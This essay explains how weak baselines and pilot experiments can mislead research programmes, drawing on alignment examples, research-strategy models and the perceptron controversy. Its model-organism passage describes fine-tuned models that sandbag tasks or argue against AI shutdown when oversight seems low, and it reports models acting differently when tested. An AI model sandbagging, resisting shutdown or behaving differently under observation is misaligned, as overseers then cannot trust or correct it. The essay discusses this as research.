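# When simple baselines mislead alignment research agendas

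## What a baseline is and how it can steer a research program

In machine learning, a baseline is the result that researchers compare a new method against, or the simple method that produces that result. A score means little without one. For example, if 95% of a hospital's X-ray images show healthy patients, a program that labels 90% of the images correctly does worse than a rule that always answers "healthy".

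Baselines also influence what researchers study next. A research agenda is a sustained plan of work by a team or a field, built on shared assumptions about which problems and methods matter. Many agendas start by trying the simplest available method on the easiest available test case. If that first experiment goes well, the agenda attracts people and money; if it goes badly, the team often moves on. AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, works this way too. The first result can be a false positive, which makes an unpromising line of work look promising or an unsolved problem look solved, or a false negative, which makes a promising line of work look hopeless.

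### Four meanings of the word

The weakest baseline is a trivial predictor, a rule that learns nothing from the inputs. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, count a predictor as trivial if it returns a constant, such as the most common answer in the training data, or applies a fixed rule with no numbers fitted to the data. A ready-made example is *DummyClassifier* from scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library. It ignores the input features, the facts about each case that a real classifier would learn from.

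Research papers more often use "baseline" for a simple competing method that researchers score on the same task. This may be an older or plainer technique that learns from the data, or one that encodes an engineer's rule of thumb. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers systems that learn by trial and error, sets out a progression of such methods. For a network of drones that relay phone signals, the progression starts with a rule such as "connect each user to the nearest drone". It then moves to classical optimisation, simple learning methods and finally the strongest rival algorithms.

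In machine learning, a placebo control is a random or untrained version of a method that researchers put through the full procedure to see what score it gets without having learned anything. Suppose a technique for examining the inside of an AI model finds sensible-looking patterns in a trained model. If it finds equally sensible patterns in a model whose internal connections were set at random, the patterns are poor evidence of what the trained model learned. Comparison with a trivial predictor would not reveal this problem, because a trivial predictor does not use the technique.

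People also use "baseline" more loosely for the pilot experiment that opens a program, a small first attempt that helps a team decide whether a larger effort is worthwhile. The team then judges later results against that first one. Medicine has a formal version, the randomised pilot trial, which *Optimising error rates in programmes of pilot and definitive trials* (Wilson, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes as a smaller copy of the planned full trial, run mainly to guide the decision on whether to go ahead with the full one. In AI research, a pilot may be a week's work on one small model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), from a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of AI models, recommends such a start as a policy, with the simplest methods first and a proxy task, which is a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a goal nobody can yet test directly.

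### Simple baseline strength

A simple competing method rarely matches a complex one exactly, so it helps to have a number for how close it comes. Ellington and colleagues introduced one in a study of 36 scientific prediction tasks. Simple baseline strength is the share of the complex method's gain over a trivial predictor that the simple method recovers:

simple baseline strength = (simple baseline − trivial predictor) / (complex method − trivial predictor)

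In a yes-or-no task where half the answers are "yes", a trivial predictor scores 0.50. If a complex method scores 0.90 and a simple one scores 0.88, their gains over the trivial predictor are 0.40 and 0.38, so the simple method achieves 95% of the complex method's gain.

Dividing 0.88 by 0.90 would give 0.98, but that ratio includes all the answers the simple method could have got right by guessing. Subtracting the trivial predictor's score matters more when one answer dominates. If 85% of the cases had the answer "yes", the trivial predictor would score 0.85, and the ratio for those two scores would be 0.03 / 0.05, or 0.60.

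A value of 0 means the simple method does no better than the trivial predictor, 1 means it matches the complex method, and anything above 1 means it beats the complex method. The formula also works for error rates, where lower is better, because the numerator and denominator both change sign. It requires a complex method that beats the trivial predictor, and it becomes unstable when the margin between those two is small. If the trivial predictor scores 0.88 and the complex method scores 0.90, a change of one percentage point in the simple method's score moves the ratio by 0.5.

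A strength of 0.95 also doesn't settle whether the complex method is worth having. In the worked case, the complex method makes 10 errors per hundred answers and the simple method makes 12. Having a sixth fewer errors could matter a great deal in cancer screening but hardly at all in film recommendations.

### Four ways a baseline misleads

A weak baseline makes a new method look better than it is, which produces false positives. Baselines are often weak because researchers neglect them. Most methods have settings that a researcher must choose, such as how quickly a model adjusts to new data. If a researcher tunes the new method for weeks but runs the old one on default settings, the comparison measures tuning effort as much as the quality of the methods. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* reserves the term "strong baseline" for one that received at least as much tuning and computing as the proposed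 method.

Many published comparisons fall short of that standard. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) collected results for methods that learn from networks of connected items. In 67.1% of the papers analysed, at least one result was significantly worse than one that another paper had already reported for the same method. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a similar finding by McGreivy and Hakim, who examined 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve partial differential equations (which describe fluid flow and much other physics) faster than standard numerical methods. Sixty under-reported the numerical baselines.

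The choice of competitors matters as well as their tuning. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) examines methods for choosing which columns of a dataset a model should use. New methods won between 33.3% and 100% of their comparisons, and generally won more often when their inventors had used fewer datasets and fewer competitors. The paper recommends always comparing new methods with KBest, a quick standard method, and with simply keeping every column.

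The test case can produce a false positive too, if it is so easy that every technique succeeds. For example, five techniques might all find a hidden fault in an AI model because the model will describe the fault to anyone who asks. A team that tried only the most elaborate technique would report a success, and might conclude that finding hidden faults is a solved problem. Comparing the technique with a trivial predictor would not reveal the mistake, because the trivial predictor would fail the test. The team would have to try something simple, like asking the model, and see that it succeeds as well.

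False negatives arise when the easy version of an idea fails and researchers drop the whole idea. In a medical example from Wilson and colleagues, a conventional statistical test on a pilot trial with 35 patients in each group would detect a modest but real benefit only 23% of the time. A team that relied on the pilot alone would abandon the effective treatment more than three-quarters of the time. Small pilots can also err in the other direction, and *Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?* (2019) warns that their estimates may lead to wrong decisions "either to proceed or not to proceed".

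In AI research, too few trials is only one reason a pilot can miss a good idea. The idea may also need a larger model than the pilot used, more data, or a month of tuning that a quick first attempt doesn't get. Wrongly abandoning an idea is also harder to discover than a false positive. Researchers run more experiments on an idea that seems to work, and some of these may expose the error, but they collect no new evidence on an idea they have abandoned.

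A baseline can also suit a different question from the one the new method is for, which can make the method look better or worse than it is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives an example of a false positive. A learning method designed to respect safety limits will cause fewer violations than a standard algorithm with no such limits, so beating that algorithm proves little. The textbook's rule is that baselines should match the claim. A false negative would result from comparing a search engine with a list of bookmarks using only pages the user has already bookmarked. The bookmarks would be faster every time, but the test would leave out finding new pages, which is what the search engine is for.

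### What a simple start is good for

The first benefit is low cost, and skipping an inexpensive test can lead to more spending later. Small pilot trials often miss real effects, so several medical researchers advise against using them to test effectiveness. Wilson and colleagues object that without such a test, every treatment goes on to the full trial, including useless ones. They recalculated the design of OK-Diabetes, a pilot trial of supported self-management for adults with learning disabilities and type 2 diabetes, by weighing the cost of recruiting patients against the value of a better treatment. Under their assumptions, the best pilot did test effectiveness, but with a lenient threshold that would let through 39% of treatments with no effect and 89% of those with the effect the trial was designed to detect. Its advantage over a pilot with no test equalled the cost of recruiting and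 following up 66 participants.

A strong simple method also gives early warning. If a one-line formula matches a large model in the first week, the team finds out before it has spent two years on the large model. Anyone can also run the same baseline, such as KBest or scikit-learn's dummy classifier, on the same data. Because simple baseline strength has no units, it allows comparisons between tasks that researchers score in different ways.

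### Tools and test models in alignment research

Most current AI systems are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network as a set of interconnected nodes, arranged in layers, that learns patterns by adjusting the connections between the nodes. The strengths of those connections are the model's weights. A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text. Developers often fine-tune these models, which means training them further on a smaller, chosen dataset. For example, fine-tuning a model on courteous replies makes it more likely to reply courteously.

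A model's weights stay fixed once training ends. Its activations are the numbers it computes for each input on the way to its output. White-box methods use a model's weights or activations, while black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off a model's activations. To build one for truthfulness, a researcher might record the activations for a thousand true and a thousand false statements, then find a multiplier for each activation such that the weighted total tends to be high for true statements and low for false ones. The probe labels a new statement true if its total passes a threshold. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that probes can find only concepts that someone has already thought to look for. Steering changes a model's behavior by adding to its activations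 or overwriting them while it runs, for example to make it flatter users less.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a way to list the concepts in a model's activations without naming them beforehand. It is a small additional network that rewrites the activations as a few active features out of many, and then rebuilds the original activations from those features. One common version learns by minimising

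‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where x is the list of activations, x̂ the rebuilt copy and z the list of features. The first term penalises errors in the copy. The second penalises active features, and λ sets how heavily. The hope is that each feature will have a readable meaning, and some do: Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, mention early examples that responded to Arabic text and to citations in scientific papers.

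Peng and colleagues also argue that the field had judged SAEs by baselines suited to a different question. Two large evaluations had found SAEs no better than simple methods at detecting or steering a concept the researcher had named in advance, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team had deprioritized its SAE research in response. SAEs may be more useful when nobody knows the concept yet, as when a researcher wants to learn which themes in news headlines attract readers. A probe trained to predict readership could forecast it without identifying the themes. If this argument is right, the evaluations were sound but pessimism about SAEs in general was a false negative. The evidence that SAEs help find unknown concepts rested mainly on two lines of work, which is limited support for so broad a claim.

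Just as biologists use fruit flies and mice as model organisms, alignment researchers test methods on AI models that they have deliberately trained to have a known unusual or undesired behaviour. These are also called model organisms. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes five, all fine-tuned from the language model Qwen3-8B. One completes about 25–60% of a list of tasks and then stops. Another argues against shutting down AI systems and presents self-preservation as a practical concern. Each fault appears only when the model's standing instructions indicate low oversight. Each model also has a control, trained on the same user prompts but with well-behaved answers. A detection method that flags both is probably detecting the fine-tuning rather than the fault.

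### Why alignment depends on stand-ins

Alignment researchers need model organisms because the AI systems of most concern, those both able and disposed to escape human control, do not exist yet. Holden Karnofsky called this the "lab mice problem" in Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022). AI systems at the time were not advanced enough to show the behaviours that worried him, such as deceiving their supervisors, and he compared the research to studying human medicine with only mice to experiment on. Car makers, by contrast, can predict fairly well from a test crash what would happen in a real one. Karnofsky therefore wanted better model organisms, including systems trained specifically to deceive. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, values them as "a testing ground for iteration".

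The 2022 picture is partly out of date, because researchers can now study at least one of the worrying behaviours directly. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reported that by February 2026 some models could distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. In late 2025, though, Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that people could still understand what current models were doing by reviewing it themselves, with some help from AI when the records were long. Researchers who wanted to study the supervision of systems beyond such review therefore still had to imitate the situation, for example by having a weak model supervise a stronger one.

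Every stand-in involves a guess about how hard the real problem will be. A planted fault may be cruder than one that arises by itself, in which case even poor detection methods will succeed. An idea may also fail only because today's models lack an ability it depends on. In most of machine learning, ordinary use exposes such errors fairly soon. For example, a speech recogniser that did well on an easy test will make mistakes once customers start using it. Alignment researchers may not discover their errors until the systems they worry about are already in use.

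## Theory: whether the easy experiment should come first

A research project often has several parts that must all succeed, and the team has to decide which to attempt first. Many people begin with the easiest, because it gives them visible progress and practice for the rest. In *Research as a stochastic decision process*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2018) argues that this wastes time. Steinhardt used to work that way, and often finished the easy parts before hitting an obstacle in the hard one that ruined the plan.

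His alternative is to order the parts by how much information each gives per unit of time, which isn't the same as starting with the hardest. A long but familiar calculation may be hard work and almost certain to succeed. A short step that nobody on the team has tried could show within a day that the project won't work, so it makes sense to try that step first.

### A worked example

Suppose a project has two independent parts. Part A takes 1 week and succeeds 90% of the time, and part B takes 4 weeks and succeeds 30% of the time. The project needs both, so the team stops as soon as one fails. If it starts with A, it spends a week on A and then has a 90% chance of going on to B:

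1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 expected weeks

If it starts with B, it spends four weeks on B and has only a 30% chance of going on to A:

4 + 0.3 × 1 = 4.3 expected weeks

The team should therefore start with B, although A is easier and quicker. With more than two independent parts, the team can find the best order by dividing each part's chance of failure by the time it takes, then working from the highest result to the lowest. Here A scores 0.1 / 1 = 0.10 per week and B scores 0.7 / 4 = 0.175 per week.

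This calculation assumes that failures appear only at the end of a part. Steinhardt also gives a version for failures that can appear at any time, in which a part with success probability p and duration t has a failure rate of −ln(p) / t. The rates are about 0.11 per week for A and 0.30 for B, so B still goes first. In closer cases the two versions can give different orders. One of Steinhardt's examples pairs a 30-minute task that succeeds 90% of the time with a four-hour task that succeeds 40% of the time. The easy task should go first if failures appear only at the end, but the hard task has a slightly higher failure rate and should go first if they can appear at any time.

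Starting with the easy part is sometimes right. If all the parts are equally likely to fail, the team should start with the quickest, since a failure there would save it from attempting the longer ones.

### Pilots and false alarms

Steinhardt also recommends checking whether each part is feasible before completing any of them. If a project needs a large dataset, for instance, the team can download a few thousand examples and read some by hand. It can also build a prototype that looks up the right answers in place of one difficult component. If the prototype still performs badly, there is no point in building the real component. Simple baselines, by contrast, are useful because they quickly show a level of performance that the team can certainly reach.

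Suppose the team in the example can run a one-week pilot that detects half of the cases in which B would fail. B fails 70% of the time, so the team drops 35% of its projects after the pilot and goes on to B with the other 65%:

1 + 0.65 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.9 expected weeks

If the team repeatedly draws fresh projects of the same kind, weeks of work per success is a better measure. Both parts succeed 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of the time, so the team needs 4.3 / 0.27 = 15.9 weeks per success without the pilot and 14.4 with it.

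These figures assume the pilot never gives a false alarm, meaning the team never drops a B that would have worked. The last row of the table shows what happens if the team drops half of the Bs that would have worked.

| Plan | Expected weeks per project | Chance of success | Weeks per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 4.6 | 27% | 17.0 |
| B, then A | 4.3 | 27% | 15.9 |
| Pilot, then B, then A | 3.9 | 27% | 14.4 |
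| The same, with false alarms for half of the workable Bs | 3.15 | 13.5% | 23.3 |

With that many false alarms, running the pilot is worse than skipping it. A team that tracked only the time it spent on each project would still think this was the best plan in the table, and would think it even better to drop every project after a week.

If f is the share of workable Bs that the team drops after the pilot, the pilot breaks even when

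(3.9 − 1.5f) / (0.27 × (1 − f)) = 4.3 / 0.27

which gives f = 1/7, or about 14%. The break-even rate depends heavily on how much the full experiment costs. If B took 20 weeks instead of 4, the same one-week pilot would be worth running with a false alarm rate of up to about 42%. A pilot that took no time at all would help whenever it led the team to drop a larger share of the unworkable ideas than of the workable ones.

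Real teams don't know these probabilities. Steinhardt invented the numbers in his own examples, and his evidence for the method is his own experience. After more than a year of little progress, he adopted it and finished about one project every four months, but he made other changes too.

The false alarm rate is especially hard to estimate, because teams collect no further evidence on ideas they have dropped. Steinhardt suggests a partial remedy, which is to ask why an experiment failed. One attempt may test only a thousandth of the ways to carry out an idea, so its failure is weak evidence about the rest. Teams have much better grounds for giving up if they find a reason that would defeat every version of the idea, though people can mistake a narrow failure for a general one, as happened with perceptrons, an early type of neural network.

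The calculation also assumes an endless supply of equally promising projects. A field with only five plausible ideas can't replace one it wrongly rejects, so it should tolerate fewer false alarms than the break-even figure suggests.

### When a whole field shares its early results

One team's misleading result can also change what other teams do. The philosopher Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), shows how this could happen with four imaginary medical researchers, who must choose between a well-understood old treatment and a new one that may be better or worse. Their estimates of the probability that the new treatment is better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on whichever treatment looks better, so only the last two try the new one.

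Suppose the new treatment is better, but both experiments happen to come out slightly against it. Each result had a 40% chance if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. The four researchers share the results and use Bayes's rule to update their estimates of the probability that the new treatment is better. Even the most optimistic now puts it at only 0.46, so all four work on the old treatment. That work gives them no information about the new one, so they never discover their mistake.

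The chance of two such unlucky results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about her colleague's experiment, her estimate would have stayed at about 0.56 and she would have tried the new treatment again.

Zollman then simulated larger groups, using a model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. The simulated researchers start with random beliefs, test the option they prefer, and see their contacts' results as well as their own. In a "cycle" each researcher has two contacts, and in a "complete" network everyone sees everyone's results. Across 10,000 runs of each arrangement, the cycles settled on the better option more often than the complete networks did, but took much longer. Unlucky results in one part of a cycle don't reach everyone at once, so some researchers keep testing the better option.

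Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor re-ran the simulations with different numbers (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) and found that this advantage appears only under narrow conditions. Zollman had given the old option a success rate of 50% and the new one 50.1%, a difference so small that even 1,000 trials could easily favor the wrong option. With ten researchers, the cycle's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank in large groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the cycle reached the right answer in every run and the complete network in 99.12% of them, but the cycle took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network.

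The effect is strongest in small groups that run small experiments on options of similar quality. Those conditions seem more typical of a new research agenda than of a large, established field, so the model may be relevant to pilot experiments in alignment. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues see better remedies than keeping researchers ignorant of each other's work. Some researchers could keep testing options that look unpromising, or the field could require more data before rejecting an option.

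Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. In the early twentieth century some researchers blamed bacteria and others blamed excess acid. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomach linings of 1,180 people, but his method was unsuitable for detecting spiral bacteria. In the 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered a spiral bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, that turned out to be the major cause of ulcers. Zollman held that the field had abandoned the bacterial theory too early because Palmer's study was widely accepted.

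That account is probably wrong about the timing. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the decade before Palmer's study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 mentioned acid. The search covered one database and one language, so it could have missed bacterial research published elsewhere. But if the bacterial theory had already lost nearly all its supporters, Palmer's study can't have been the main reason.

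The episode may still be an example of a false negative. Early supporters of the bacterial theory had picked the wrong bacteria, and other researchers couldn't replicate their results. One supporter, Edward Rosenow, thought the infection started in places like the teeth and tonsils and recommended removing the infected tissue. Meanwhile, treatments that reduced stomach acid seemed to work, which gave doctors a reason to keep studying acid. Radomski and colleagues don't claim to know which factors mattered most, but on this account the field dropped a correct idea after poor first attempts at it, while a rival idea was producing useful treatments.

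### Choosing experiments at random

Zollman has since worked with the cognitive scientist Marina Dubova and Arseny Moskvichev on a more radical challenge to how scientists choose experiments. Their study appeared in *Collective Intelligence* in February 2026, and the Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026) summarises it. Simulated scientists explored an artificial world and shared what they found. Those who chose experiments at random developed better theories than those who tried to confirm their theories, tried to falsify them, or looked for cases on which two theories disagreed.

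The scientists with a strategy never found out that they were doing worse, and Jessica Hullman's discussion of an early draft, *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?* (2022), explains why. Each theory was a small neural network that compressed observations and rebuilt them. Dubova's team scored each theory on the data the simulated scientists had collected and on a representative sample of the whole artificial world. Strategic scientists collected data that were less varied and easier to explain, so their theories did well on those data and badly on the representative sample.

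A team that always uses the easiest test cases could make the same mistake, since it would have no data from the hard ones. Something similar may have happened in behavioural game theory, which studies how people play strategic games. In a comment on Hullman's post, a reader named Sandro recalled a dispute over whether people play as Nash equilibrium predicts. Believers kept choosing games where the theory worked well, and sceptics chose ones where it worked badly. Other researchers eventually proposed testing it on randomly selected games.

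Hullman doubts that scientists could choose all their experiments at random. A researcher must first decide what the possible experiments are, and that already takes a theory of what matters. Dubova replied in the comments that perfect falsification is just as hard to achieve in practice. She added that her team had looked for a setting where the theory-guided strategies did better and had not found one.

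Dubova was later part of a team that did find one. Musslick, Hewson and colleagues (2023), in *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research*, replaced the artificial world with four established models of human cognition. A program chose ten experiments at a time for 50 rounds and fitted a simple statistical model to the results. Choosing experiments to falsify the fitted model beat random choice on one of the four, a model of how people choose between gambles, but its error was only about 2% lower. It did worse than random choice on the other three, with 23% higher error on a model of how people switch between tasks. Choosing experiments on which two fitted models disagreed did worse than random choice on all four. Choosing experiments as different as possible from earlier ones did about as well as random choice, which suggests that variety matters more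 than randomness.

Neither simulation includes the decisions that make pilot experiments difficult. The programmers had already chosen which variables an experiment could change and over what range, but a team starting a new agenda has to choose these itself. Every experiment also required the same resources, so there was no reason to prefer a one-week pilot to a one-year study. Dubova thinks it is too early for scientists to give up planned experiments. A more modest lesson is that a team with time for five pilots should run them on five different kinds of test case.

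Some evidence from real laboratories also suggests that exploration helps. *Exploit or Explore?*, an empirical study of how scientific labs allocate their resources, estimates that the labs would have produced substantially less work, with fewer citations, if they had not explored. This supports trying unfamiliar ideas, but it is not evidence for choosing them at random.

### The charge that easy work misses the problem

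A pilot experiment can be easy to run and accurate but still address the wrong question. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), the philosopher and AI critic Hubert Dreyfus described one way this happens. Researchers who get a simple program to work tend to assume they are on a continuous path to full machine intelligence, so any improvement counts as progress. His brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards landing on the moon.

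The comparison is persuasive because everyone knows that climbing trees doesn't lead to spaceflight. Researchers rarely know in advance where an approach will lead, and some modest first steps do lead to major advances. Early language models could do little more than continue a passage of text, but developers turned them into systems that write working software, largely by using more data and computing power. An early success is some evidence that an approach will keep working, though weaker evidence if the later steps need an ability that the first one didn't.

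*The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), an essay by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, opens with the old joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers make the same mistake by working on easy problems and neglecting the ones that could decide whether humanity survives.

Wentworth explains this with two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. She learns why the problem is hard, sees that she is making no progress and moves to another topic. Bob spends the same months on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. He produces some small results, so he carries on and keeps getting funded. If this happens often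 enough, most of the people left in the field will be working on easy problems. Wentworth also thinks that many newcomers see no way to start on a hard problem, turn away within seconds, and then find reasons for working on something else.

Wentworth acknowledges that the easy problems could still be the right ones. Funding and visible progress would draw people to them either way, so their popularity doesn't show that the field has gone wrong. Steinhardt's reasoning also supports a limited defence of looking under the streetlight. If there is a 10% chance that the keys are there, where a search takes a minute, and a 90% chance that they are in the park, where it takes an hour, the drunk should check under the light first and then go to the park. The danger in Wentworth's account is that funders reward researchers for continuing to look under the light after they have already searched there.

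In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is more specific about what the field is neglecting. He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will suddenly extend to many new areas, while the good behaviour its developers trained into it will not. He calls this the "sharp left turn" and compares it to human evolution, which favoured people who had more children but also produced a species that invented birth control. Soares reviews about a dozen approaches to alignment and concludes that most of them ignore this problem, avoid it or assume it won't arise.

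Most of the conversations in his essay are imaginary, and he warns that he may have misrepresented people's views. But he also prints a real exchange with Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, who had trained an image classifier on pictures in which a person's expression always matched a word written on the image. They then gave it pictures in which the two conflicted, such as a smiling face with the word "SAD". They wanted it to detect that its training labels could have referred to either the face or the word, and to ask a human which was meant.

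Armstrong defended starting with such a narrow example. After many years working on the problem, he thought philosophy and mathematics had gone as far as they could, perhaps only for now, and that practical experiments were already improving the theory. Gorman added that researchers needed to scale the alignment problem down to something they could start on today. Soares was glad someone was building the tool but didn't see how it would help to direct an AI after a sharp left turn. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the essay, had made a similar objection, comparing the two problems to building a safe bridge and a safe elevator.

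The disagreement depends on whether the small problem and the large one have the same cause. Lessons from image classifiers could carry over if AI systems go wrong mainly because their training examples fit more than one goal, but they may not if a sudden gain in ability creates new difficulties. Experiments on current models are unlikely to settle this, because Soares doesn't expect much more evidence before the turn. His theory is therefore hard to test, which is a reason for caution but doesn't make it false.

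Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, works on such problems without waiting for experiments. In *My research methodology* (2021), he describes proposing a way to train an AI and then looking for a plausible story in which it goes badly wrong. If he finds one, he changes the proposal or abandons it.

The Center used this approach in its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem Alice failed to solve. The report starts with the simple baseline of training an AI to answer questions using examples that humans can check. It then describes how the AI might learn to say what a human would believe instead of what is true. Its answers would be correct on every example that humans could check, but if a thief tampered with a security camera, the AI would report that nothing was missing.

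Christiano's method risks false negatives, because a plausible story about failure doesn't show that a real system would fail that way. Ordinary training might well produce an AI that tells the truth. The method's great advantage is that an afternoon's thought can replace months of building. As in the earlier calculation, a test that takes almost no time can be worthwhile even if it leads people to reject many good ideas, provided that it removes a larger share of the bad ones and there are plenty of other ideas to try.

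### The case for experimenting early

Lawrence Chan, another alignment researcher, gives newcomers different advice in *Touch reality as soon as possible (when doing machine learning research)* (2023). He thinks they tend either to have too little contact with reality, which is more common among people from online alignment forums, or to be too reluctant to form detailed models of how things work, which is more common among people from universities and companies. Writing code counts as contact with reality only if it brings concrete feedback on an idea. Newcomers' ideas are often bad, partly because much of what experts know about machine learning isn't written down, and early tests help newcomers find their mistakes.

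Wentworth could answer that Bob was drawn to an easy problem because it offered concrete feedback. The risk is smaller if the experiment is simple but not a toy. Using an existing language model instead of fine-tuning a new one may save a researcher weeks and still let them study a capable system, whereas a tiny model may never show the behaviour of interest.

Simple methods have also solved problems that looked deep. Alignment researchers used to worry about how to stop an AI from taking instructions too literally. Then OpenAI fine-tuned a language model to give answers that human raters preferred, and the resulting system, InstructGPT, usually understood what people meant. Soares is unimpressed by such progress. He points out that training a language model to answer moral questions is no harder than training it to explain jokes, and he fears that such successes convince people that alignment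 is easy. Still, if researchers had refused to try anything so simple, they would have kept treating everyday misunderstandings as a major unsolved problem.

A simple method can fail for reasons other than its simplicity. In one project, researchers trained a language model on moves from the board game Othello and tried to read the state of the board from its activations. Linear probes did poorly at telling black pieces from white ones, which suggested that the model stored the board in some more complicated way. Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind now tries simple methods first as a rule, later trained linear probes to tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's. With this change and a few other adjustments, the probes worked.

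## The historical record: perceptrons and defences against adversarial examples

Simulations and worked examples show how an early test could mislead a field, but their numbers are invented. The history of neural networks includes two real cases, with errors in opposite directions. In the 1960s, most AI researchers gave up on neural networks, partly because of the failings of the simplest ones. In the 2010s, researchers relied on weak tests and wrongly concluded that they had protected image classifiers from attack.

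### What a single-layer perceptron computes

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network for recognising patterns, in the late 1950s with money from the US Office of Naval Research. One version, the Mark 1, had a 20-by-20 grid of inputs, 512 intermediate units that each received signals from at most 40 points on the grid, and eight output units (Olazaran, 1991, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*). Only the connections to the output units could learn, which is why later writers call it a single-layer perceptron.

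An output unit multiplies each incoming signal by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 if it doesn't. With two inputs x₁ and x₂, weights w₁ and w₂, and threshold θ, it outputs 1 when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ

Training adjusts the weights after each mistake. The perceptron convergence theorem guarantees that if some set of weights gives all the right answers, training will find one after a finite number of adjustments.

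For some tasks such weights exist. If both weights are 1 and the threshold is 1.5, the unit computes "and", because the total exceeds 1.5 only when both inputs are 1. Exclusive-or, or XOR, is different. The right answer is 1 when exactly one input is 1, which places four demands on the weights:

| x₁ | x₂ | Right answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
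| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ ≥ θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the last condition, so no amount of training can find weights that satisfy all the conditions.

One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. It switches on only when both inputs are 1, and then adds −2 to the output unit's total. If the original weights are both 1 and the threshold is 0.5, one active input gives a total of 1, and two give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Researchers in the early 1960s knew that extra units could do this, but they had no reliable way to train a network with more than one layer of adjustable connections, so they had to wire in the right units by hand.

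### What Minsky and Papert proved

Rosenblatt's best-known critic was Marvin Minsky, who argued with him at conferences. Minsky favoured symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. In 1969 he and Seymour Papert, a mathematician and colleague at MIT, published *Perceptrons*, a book about what single-layer perceptrons could and couldn't do.

Minsky and Papert allowed the intermediate units to compute anything, but only from a limited part of the grid. Perceptrons were appealing because they combined many simple local observations, and a unit that took the whole grid as input would make that combination pointless. Minsky and Papert defined the order of a perceptron as the largest number of grid points that any one unit takes as input, and asked what order each task needed.

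One task was parity, or deciding whether the number of active points is odd. With two points this is XOR, and a unit that sees both is enough. Minsky and Papert proved that computing parity on a grid of any size requires at least one unit that sees every point. Another task was connectedness, or deciding whether the active points form a single joined figure. The order needed for this grows without limit as the grid grows. On a 100-by-100 grid, units would have to see many hundreds of points each.

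A simpler version of the connectedness proof repeats the XOR argument. Suppose each unit receives input from only a small circle, and a figure in two pieces is so long that no circle covers both ends. The figure can be drawn so that a change at either end joins the pieces, but making both changes leaves two pieces again. For the perceptron to classify both single changes correctly, each must raise the total enough to cross the threshold. Making both changes raises the total even further, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the two pieces as a single figure.

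Ordinary computer programs could solve both tasks, and connectedness took very little memory. This comparison made the perceptron's failures look like a reason to prefer symbolic AI.

Minsky and Papert had no such proofs about networks with several trainable layers. They offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", said that confirming or rejecting this judgement was an important research problem, and acknowledged that someone might find a powerful learning theorem for deeper networks.

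### How the book was received

Many researchers took the book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end, although its theorems allowed other conclusions. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, attributes this reading to the growing power of symbolic AI, whose supporters controlled much of the field's funding and needed to justify their approach.

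In a 1970 review that Olazaran discusses, Rosenblatt's colleague David Block wrote that perceptron researchers had studied the simple version first as a "temporary handhold", and that Minsky and Papert had treated it as the finished design. He also questioned the choice of tasks. He argued that people can't tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, so a machine meant to imitate human perception doesn't need to either.

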